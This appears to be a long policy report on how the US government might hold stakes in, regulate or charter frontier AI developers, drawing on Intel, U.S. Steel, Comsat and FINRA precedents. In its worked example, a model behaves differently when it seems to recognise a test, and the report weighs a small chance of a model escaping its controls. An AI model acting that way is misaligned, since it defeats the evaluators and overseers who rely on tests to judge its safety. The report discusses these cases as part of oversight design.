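Other terms covered pay, supplies from abroad and acquisitions. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that the government later used its special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street calls this inappropriate pressure, but the published list included plant closures, so Nippon Steel knew of the risk when it bought the company. The episode is good evidence that a specific veto works, and it shows that a government can use a veto granted on national security grounds to protect local jobs.

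In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, the chip maker, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, but it gained little control over the company. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. It got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the option to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages a sale but doesn't let the government block one.

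The Intel stake did extremely well as an investment. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* put Intel's share price at around $120, which would make the government's 433 million shares worth about $52 billion. That success probably explains some of the interest in AI stakes, but it is weak evidence that they would provide oversight, because the government gave up nearly all its influence over Intel.

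| Stake | Income | Votes, seats and vetoes | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of all dividends and gains | Half of the votes; representatives on every board | Board papers |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 percent of dividends and gains | No special rights reported | Ordinary shareholders' limited access to records |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10 percent of dividends and gains | Votes with the board on most matters; no seat | No special rights |
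| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | Veto over listed decisions; one director | Board papers, through the director |
| British Telecom, 1984–97 | None from the special share | Veto over changes to listed articles; two directors | Board papers, through the directors |

The U.S. government could offer Intel the grants it owed and Nippon Steel approval for its merger with U.S. Steel, but it has little comparable to offer frontier AI developers. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington held stakes by November 2026 and considers the stakes bids for control without an exit strategy. The British government kept its special share in British Telecom for 13 years and at least had a clear point at which it no longer needed it, whereas Lutnick called the U.S. Steel share "perpetual".

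### Would a government regulate a company it owned?

Critics of public stakes worry that a government would protect the companies it owned. A larger stake would give it more reason to do so. If a new safety rule reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, or $96.5 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $4.8 billion, while one with a 50 percent stake would lose $48 billion.

The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes their profits at 21 percent, so a 5 percent stake would add to an existing conflict of interest. Shares would change which companies the government wants to succeed. It collects tax from whichever company wins, but it would lose money if a new competitor beat the companies whose shares it held. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) also notes that the government would have a reason to help these companies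 grow.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees that the public should share in AI companies' profits but doubts that owning shares would give it much influence over them. It cites Norway, whose national fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its own climate policy. The essay recommends treating profit-sharing and influence over companies as separate goals. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects public stakes altogether and would rely on broad taxes or generally applicable rules.

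Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, replies that a stake created by Congress would be more accountable and transparent, and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. He cites Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue that public pension funds and the funds of Norway and Alaska already own shares in private companies. These funds are good precedents for collecting income but less helpful on control, because they mostly try to make money and seldom tell companies what to do.

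Another reply to the critics is that a regulator can favour an industry without owning any of it. In Comsat's case, the FCC protected the carriers' income in 1966 although it owned no shares in them. This shows the need to guard against capture in any design, but it hardly justifies adding a financial motive.

#### One owner for every competitor

American Action Forum's objection about competition is more serious for Sanders's bill than for OpenAI's offer. US law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies. Under the bill, the commission would have representatives on the boards of all the large AI companies, all pursuing the same five goals. The bill tells the commission not to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

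Some coordination might be what the public needs. A common owner could ask all the companies to slow down together, so that none lost customers by being careful alone. But the same owner could keep prices high, and would have a strong reason to, since it would receive half of the extra profit. Congress could instead allow companies to coordinate only on safety, as Thomas proposes, without giving them a common owner.

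#### What happened at other part-owned companies?

R Street bases its historical case on three European companies. One is Deutsche Telekom, in which Germany kept a large stake after privatising it in 1996. R Street blames that stake for the country's slow progress in broadband. But the company was also protecting its old copper network, which seems to explain the slow progress better than public ownership does. AT&T, which had no government shareholders, also held back inventions that threatened its telephone business.

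Even R Street's account of Airbus, the aircraft maker founded by European governments, is mixed. After production of the A380 ran more than two years late, at an initial cost of $7 billion, French and German leaders negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. But Airbus also became a successful rival to Boeing, something private investors had not managed to create.

The French carmaker Renault is the best of the three examples. In 2015 its board proposed keeping one vote for each share. The French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent, and used the votes to defeat the proposal. A separate law then gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes. The case shows how much a determined government can do with a minority stake. France used ordinary shares, although R Street describes the case as a golden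 share trap. A properly written golden share would have given the government narrower powers, because it would have listed the vetoes allowed.

R Street also fears that a government with shares would influence what AI models tell people. This is a stronger argument against government stakes in AI companies than in steel companies, because a change to a chatbot's answers is harder to notice than a factory being kept open. The list of decisions the government can veto could exclude the content of answers, but a President who can help or hurt the company in many other ways might still make requests about it.

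### An industry body under government supervision

Several plans would give the government no shares. The best developed are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can change its rules.

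Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June and called its version a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in favour of an industry-funded standards body. He hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

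*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), describes Hassabis's plan, under which companies would submit models to a review body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it to offer a model in the United States.

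The Treasury-backed plan had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, by July. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service still described it only as a reported proposal. The public does not know what powers the new regulator would have.

#### How Thomas's version would work

Thomas would require every company with a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to join. The same threshold quickly made California's SB 1047 outdated. He accepts that the threshold is imprecise and would let the government supervisor replace it later with a test of what models can do. Existing members would not control the threshold, since they might set it to suit themselves.

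The body's technical staff would draft the safety rules, and the board and the supervisor would approve them. If the body missed a deadline for writing a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could impose its own. Separate enforcement staff would examine how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and models that a company used only internally would also have to pass them.

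A company that disagreed with a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use.

Thomas would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates advanced models. Thomas prefers CAISI to the SEC, which knows how to supervise industry bodies but not how to test a model for cyber or biological threats. OpenAI's policy paper likewise describes CAISI as having the core expertise.

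Congress could give an ordinary agency the same powers. Thomas replies that it never has, and that it does not pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that each of the body's engineers would cost. This is a fair practical argument, but it also means that the plan depends on the industry's money, and most of the objections stem from that dependence.

#### Could the industry control its own regulator?

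FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would similarly give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. That margin is thin, because if FINRA's ten industry governors voted together, they would need only one public governor to tie and two to win. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

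Thomas could make this worse by requiring a new independent governor to win the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the existing independent ones. He wants governors whom the companies respect, but this rule would let the companies reject anyone they expected to be tough. It would be like letting AT&T and ITT veto the President's choices for Comsat's board. The supervisor could also veto candidates, but that would help only if the supervisor wanted stronger enforcement than the industry did.

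But AI companies compete with each other much more than Comsat's carriers did. Thomas expects some company will usually benefit when the body enforces a rule against a rival. He proposes that member companies jointly elect the industry governors, so that no single company has a guaranteed seat. Competition and joint elections would help protect against one dominant company, but they would not stop all the companies from agreeing on weak rules.

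Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers paid them for ratings. Under their proposal, companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Thomas would instead collect a levy from companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer controlled the budget. His plan is easier to finance, but it does less to remove the conflict of interest because some of those sellers, including Google, also develop frontier models.

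Both plans call for inspectors to have guaranteed access. Evaluators currently see only what a company allows, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would write access and several years of funding into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want rules for handling secret findings before there are any, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.

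They doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe from one set of tests. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state plainly that early results were provisional. This fits METR's experience with Anthropic's risk report. This kind of certification would also reassure the public less than a simple pass or fail.

A body with binding powers would need a new law. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then refuse to buy models from companies that ignored the rules. This approach would be quick but would have little effect on a company that sold mostly to private customers.

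### Certificates that developers can decline

Ball's plan would make certification voluntary and reward developers that take part with protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Private certifiers, overseen by government, would write standards and inspect the developers that chose them. Several certifiers could try different methods, which is attractive when nobody knows the best way to test a model.

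Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. The government could withdraw that certifier's authority, but it would need to know enough about AI testing to recognise the leniency, and it might do so only after an accident.

A developer could also decline certification and release its model anyway. The plan would work best on companies that fear lawsuits. It would have little effect on a company that cared more about being first, or on one that kept its most dangerous models in its own data centres, since the legal protection covers misuse by customers.

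### Who has to prove what?

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

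In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training as well as risky products. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would address a danger that a review before release would miss, because a company can use a model for research long before selling it.

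| Plan | Who writes the standards | Who inspects | Who can stop a model | On what showing, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | The industry body, with the supervisor's approval | The body's enforcement staff | The body before release; the supervisor afterwards | The model has not passed its tests; no fixed period |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | The same body | Nobody at first; later the body, if it withholds approval | Test results, within a review of up to 30 days |
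| Treasury-backed plan | Probably a regulator reporting to the SEC | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A body that takes no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Not specified | Continuous monitoring instead of a single test |
| Ball | Private certifiers | The same certifiers | Nobody | An uncertified developer loses protection from some lawsuits |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not reported | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
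| Amodei's plan | Not specified | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, including during training | Risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before some internal uses |

The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of institution. Nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model well, so many cases will be uncertain. Anthropic's draft bill would tend to allow release in these cases. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report, for instance, would not have proved that a catastrophe was imminent. Thomas's plan would tend to delay release, because the developer must pass the tests first.

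Delaying releases would also make customers wait longer for useful models and be harder on small developers than on large ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since AT&T also proposed its own terms in 1913 and did very well out of them. But AT&T gave up almost nothing with its promise about long-distance lines, whereas a compulsory wait of two or three months would slow Anthropic's own research. The wait could also protect Anthropic from competitors, depending on which companies had to wait.

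## What would a charter for a frontier AI developer have to contain?

No government has chartered a frontier AI developer, so there is no existing charter to assess. The one drafted below is original to this report. Its clauses come from the histories of RCA, Comsat, AT&T and Intelsat, with changes where the old versions failed.

### Chartering a company that already exists

Congress wrote Comsat's charter before the company had any shareholders to object, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have shareholders, directors and rules of their own. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) sets out a way to charter existing companies. Every company with gross receipts above $1 billion a year would need a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Companies would stay incorporated in their states, but federal rules would prevail over state rules if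 they conflicted.

A revenue test would cover supermarket chains and could miss a new laboratory that trained a frontier model before it had any customers. A threshold based on annual spending on AI research, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, would be more accurate.

Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies. Public directors on Alphabet's board would spend most of their time on search and advertising, so the charter should require such a parent to put its frontier AI work into a subsidiary with its own board. The security duties should still cover the whole group, so that the parent can't avoid them by training its next model outside the subsidiary.

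### The clauses

| Clause | Precedent and its fault | Rule for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Comsat's goals conflicted, so it could defend almost any decision | Safety and security come before profit; a list of specific duties follows |
| Board | The President's three Comsat directors had no stated task, and their seats were often empty | Three public directors out of fifteen, with access to all files and a duty to report |
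| Ownership | AT&T was Comsat's owner, customer and competitor at once | No rival or major supplier may elect a director or hold more than 10 percent of the votes |
| Security | RCA's limits on foreign votes held, but it secretly gave telegrams to the government | Strict limits on who can reach the weights; no customer data without a court order |
| Inspection | Congress dropped the official who would have read all of Comsat's files | Permanent inspectors whom the company cannot choose, pay or dismiss |
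| Sanctions | Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce Comsat's purpose, and only in court | A short automatic pause, then fines, then loss of privileges |
| Research | AT&T opened its patents only after a lawsuit | Share safety methods from the start; keep weights and dangerous findings secret |
| Review date | Comsat kept its exclusive right to sell Intelsat capacity long after rivals appeared | Privileges expire after three years unless Congress renews them |

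Warren's bill repeats Comsat's mistake about purpose. A chartered company would have to create a "general public benefit", which the bill defines as a material positive impact on society. Its directors would have to consider shareholders, workers, customers, communities, the environment and other interests, but would not have to put any of them first. A director could justify releasing a risky model by saying that customers wanted it. An AI charter should rank its goals. It also needs duties that an outsider can check, such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours, because nobody can yet measure safety itself.

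The public directors would need information and permission to share it more than extra votes. Directors normally have to keep board business confidential, so the charter should require the public directors to tell the inspectors within a day if management overrules safety advice. If the President and Senate leave a seat empty for 90 days, the inspectors should fill it temporarily.

Comsat's rules on shareholders' access to records would be dangerous if applied to an AI developer. The U.S. Congress let any Comsat shareholder, however small, use inspection rights that local law reserved for larger ones. This was a sensible protection for small investors in a satellite company, but it would let a foreign intelligence service buy a single share in an AI developer and ask to inspect its records. The charter should let only the inspectors see sensitive records.

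#### Who inspects?

Anthropic already publishes long risk reports, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. The charter would turn this voluntary access into a right. Inspectors, rather than the company, would decide which findings were too dangerous to publish.

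A fixed levy on all chartered developers could pay for the inspectors, since public money may not be enough. One bill, the Great American AI Act, would give the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Thomas expects each engineer to cost $1 million a year, so that budget would pay for 100 engineers, or 20 for each of five developers, with nothing left for computers.

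The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, would have CAISI develop the tests and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. This is a good division, because companies may be more open with people who cannot punish them. But passing every warning to a separate enforcer takes time, so the charter should make an inspector's written objection trigger an automatic pause. A supervisor and the courts would decide what happens next.

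#### What can sanctions do?

Taking away a charter is slow. Under Warren's bill, a state attorney general could ask the Commerce Department's new office to revoke one. The company would have up to 180 days to reply, the office would have another 180 days to decide, and a revocation would take effect a year later. The process could take 725 days, not counting any appeal to a court. That is a fair pace for a company that has repeatedly broken the law, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous model that is already running.

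Revoking a developer's charter would also leave the developer with the model weights. The charter should therefore name a custodian to take them over and keep them secure.

#### What should a developer share?

AT&T could afford to license its old patents freely because telephone customers had already paid for the research. AI developers have no protected income like AT&T's telephone revenue, so a charter should not require them to share as much.

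The duty to share should cover methods for testing models, fixes for dangerous behaviour and reports of accidents. Intelsat set a similar limit when it shared satellite technology but not rocket technology. The limit is harder to set for AI because a better way to supervise a model may also let customers trust it with harder work. In doubtful cases, the inspectors could share a method with other chartered developers without publishing it.

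### One decision under five arrangements

The differences between board seats, shares and legal powers are clearer when someone has to stop a particular plan. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models.

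Suppose a developer has the same policy. On day 10 an outside evaluator advises against using the new model for AI research, because it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Management disagrees and decides that day to start using it on day 14 as planned, which leaves four days for anyone who wants to prevent this.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the plan | Who can object | Who can stop it | How long it takes |
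|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three government-appointed directors out of fifteen | The directors, if management tells the board | Those three directors | Any eight directors | Days for an emergency meeting, otherwise weeks |
| 5 percent ordinary shareholding | Probably nobody in government | The government, by letter or lawsuit | A court, in theory | Months |
| 50 percent ordinary shareholding | Officials, if they ask | The government, with great influence | The government and at least one other voter, by replacing directors | Ten days or more |
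| Golden share with a veto over such decisions | The holder, if the company asks for consent as it should | The holder | The holder alone | No time, if silence counts as refusal |
| Regulator that must go to court | The regulator, if the evaluator reports the danger | The regulator | A judge | Up to three days for the report, then days or weeks |

The three government directors would have 20 percent of the board's votes and would need five of the other twelve directors to form a majority. They might never get to vote on the company's use of its own models. Comsat's board had to approve large expenses, but a research team can start using a model the company already owns without buying anything.

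Under Warren's bill, employees would elect at least two-fifths of the directors, or six of the fifteen. The government's three directors could then win a vote with five of those six, without support from any director the shareholders had chosen. Employees also know the work, unlike most of the President's directors at Comsat. But employees who own shares in the company may want to move fast too.

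A 5 percent shareholding, the size Moon reported, would give the government almost no control over the company's research. Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but seldom on what researchers do. The government could sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, but the researchers could finish their work before the court ruled.

With 50 percent, the government would need only one more vote to replace the directors. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, so the meeting could be held no earlier than day 20, six days after the research began. The government could act faster by telephoning the managers, few of whom would ignore the owner of half their company. But a call leaves no public record, and the government would receive half of any profit from going ahead with the research. Wu notes that Senator Sanders's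 bill would take half of semiconductor manufacturers as well as AI developers, so the government would also profit from the demand for chips.

The golden share is the fastest way to stop the plan, although it works only if the company asks for consent. Everyone could see it when U.S. Steel wanted to close a plant, but a developer could describe its research as "testing" and a distant official would not know the difference. A golden share therefore needs inspectors as well. The holder could also approve a plan that the evaluator considered dangerous.

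#### Four days to find a judge

Anthropic's draft bill from October uses the court-based arrangement. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In the example, the report could arrive on day 13, leaving one day to prepare a case and get a ruling.

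The judge would also need strong evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model will escape its controls and cause $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $2 billion. But there is a 98 percent chance that nothing will happen, so a judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent. An evaluator who was merely unsure might have nothing to report.

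Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft does seem likely to slow the government down, but a judge would have to hear the company, which nobody had to do before the government restricted Fable 5 in June.

#### The same case under the draft charter

Under the charter drafted here, the evaluator would be one of the inspectors, and the written objection would pause the plan for 30 days. The public directors would learn of the objection the same day. The company could ask a court to end the pause early, and the supervisor would need a court's approval to extend it. Research with the new model could not start before day 40 unless the company won its appeal or the inspectors withdrew their objection.

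That is 26 days later than management wanted. Lotz quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and 26 days is more than half of six weeks. A delay of this kind would set the developer back less than a delay in training, since researchers could keep working with the previous model, but false alarms would still be a serious matter. The inspectors should have to give written reasons, and they should not be able to repeat an objection without new evidence.

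### Hard cases

#### Several developers

If one AI developer pauses, its competitors could gain almost a month on it, so all frontier developers should have the same duties. If inspectors find a fault that other companies' models probably share, they should test those models immediately so that the first company examined is not put at a disadvantage.

Five chartered developers would need fifteen public directors, because anyone who sat on two boards could carry secrets between competitors. The inspectors would have to work with all five companies, which would let them notice when one was more careless than the others but would also give spies a strong reason to target them. No inspector should be able to copy model weights, and most should work at only one company at a time.

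#### An unlawful request from the government

The telegraph companies gave their customers' messages to the NSA for decades because officials asked in secret and promised protection from prosecution. The draft charter would require a written request from a named official as well as a court order. The company would send copies of the request to the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee and publish it after two years unless a judge extended the secrecy.

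The company also needs a right to sue the government. In the Comsat Act, the U.S. Congress let the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who broke the Act or obstructed the company's work, but gave the company no matching remedy against the government. This would be a serious omission in an AI charter, because the Attorney General might work for the people whose request the company wants to challenge.

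This danger is also a reason not to give one official a golden share, because the official could threaten to veto next month's research unless the company handed over its customers' conversations. An automatic pause based on an inspector's written reasons is harder to use as a threat, though a determined President could pressure the inspectors too.

#### A rival abroad

A charter cannot slow a foreign developer that does not have one. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and each has three 30-day pauses a year. If every pause caused a full month's delay and the foreign rival never slowed, the lead would be gone in two years. The lead should last longer in practice, because other work continues during a pause and the charter's security duties make it harder for the rival to steal weights.

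Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, the charter could catch particular mistakes but could not give enough time to solve the larger problem.

The charter could let the supervisor shorten pauses if a foreign rival came close. The developer should not estimate the rival's progress, because it would nearly always have a reason to say the rival was catching up. CAISI already compares American and foreign models, so it could make the estimate. Inspections and security duties should continue however close the race becomes, since a careless developer could lose its lead in a single theft.

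#### A charter that outlives its purpose

Unlike Comsat in 1964, AI developers already have customers and investors, so a three-year term should be long enough for their privileges. At each renewal, the company would have to show Congress what the public was getting in return.

The duties should not expire on the same date, or a company could escape inspection by waiting. FirstNet shows the danger, because its supervisor's mandate ends years before AT&T's contract does. A developer should be able to give up its charter when it no longer trains frontier models. A developer that does so should still have to protect any weights that the inspectors considered dangerous. Warren's bill would similarly let a company ask to give up its charter if its receipts fell to $1 billion or less, and the office would have to decide within 180 days.

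### Should a charter be compulsory?

Senator Warren's charter would be compulsory. Existing companies would have two years to get one, and federal law would stop treating those that failed to do so as corporations. The bill was mainly about who benefits from large companies. Senator Warren's office (2024) said that the richest tenth of households owned about 93 percent of American-held shares. She introduced this version on 11 December 2024, three weeks before that Congress ended, and it did not advance.

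Davis Polk's *Senator Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act Modeled on the Public Benefit Corporation* connects the bill to the public benefit corporation, a form OpenAI and Anthropic already have. The bill's section on corporate purpose would therefore change little for them. Its board seats for employees would change more, as would its requirement that 75 percent of both shareholders and directors approve political spending on candidates. That requirement could limit AI developers' influence over the politicians who would write and renew their charters.

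The economist Jeffrey Miron objected that a heavy burden would make companies move abroad, according to the American Booksellers Association. A software company can move its headquarters fairly easily, but a frontier developer would find moving harder because it also needs enormous data centres and advanced chips. Congress could also reduce the incentive to leave by applying the charter to any developer that sold frontier models in the United States, wherever it was based.

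Losing corporate status under federal law is such a drastic penalty that a government might hesitate to impose it on a company whose models its own agencies use. A ban on training new frontier models without a charter would be narrower and easier to enforce.

#### What could the government offer instead?

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested protecting companies from some liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let a government institute review their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, by contrast, that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should mostly be free to go further. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

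Liability protection may also be a weak incentive for the largest companies. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit, protection would be worth about $100 million a year to it on average. Anthropic earned that much in a little over half a day in the third quarter of 2026. A developer of that size might give up the protection to avoid even a short delay. Protection could also leave the victims of an accident without compensation.

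Access to government computers could matter a great deal to a small laboratory but much less to the largest developers, which already buy their own computing power.

A voluntary charter therefore gives the developers most of the bargaining power. Those that already behave carefully can accept one with little change to what they do, and the others can refuse or ask for weaker terms. RCA's founders, for example, went ahead without the charter that the Navy wanted.

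Voluntary agreements are quicker, however. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. These are useful parts of a charter. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, so nobody could use it to make a company that dropped its outside auditor hire another.

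Compulsion gives the government more power, but it requires Congress to pass a law, and developers can try to shape that law, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Compulsion also increases the damage a bad government could do, so the charter should include the right to sue from the beginning.

The best arrangement is probably a short compulsory charter with an optional agreement attached. Every frontier developer would have to accept the public directors, inspections, pauses and security duties, so the most important protections would not be negotiable. Under the optional agreement, a developer could share more of its research in return for government computing.

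Even in a compulsory charter, the government could offer the companies a predictable procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the restrictions of June 2026 a "de facto" licensing scheme. A deadline for decisions and a right of appeal might be worth more to Anthropic and OpenAI than protection from lawsuits, and would burden the public much less.
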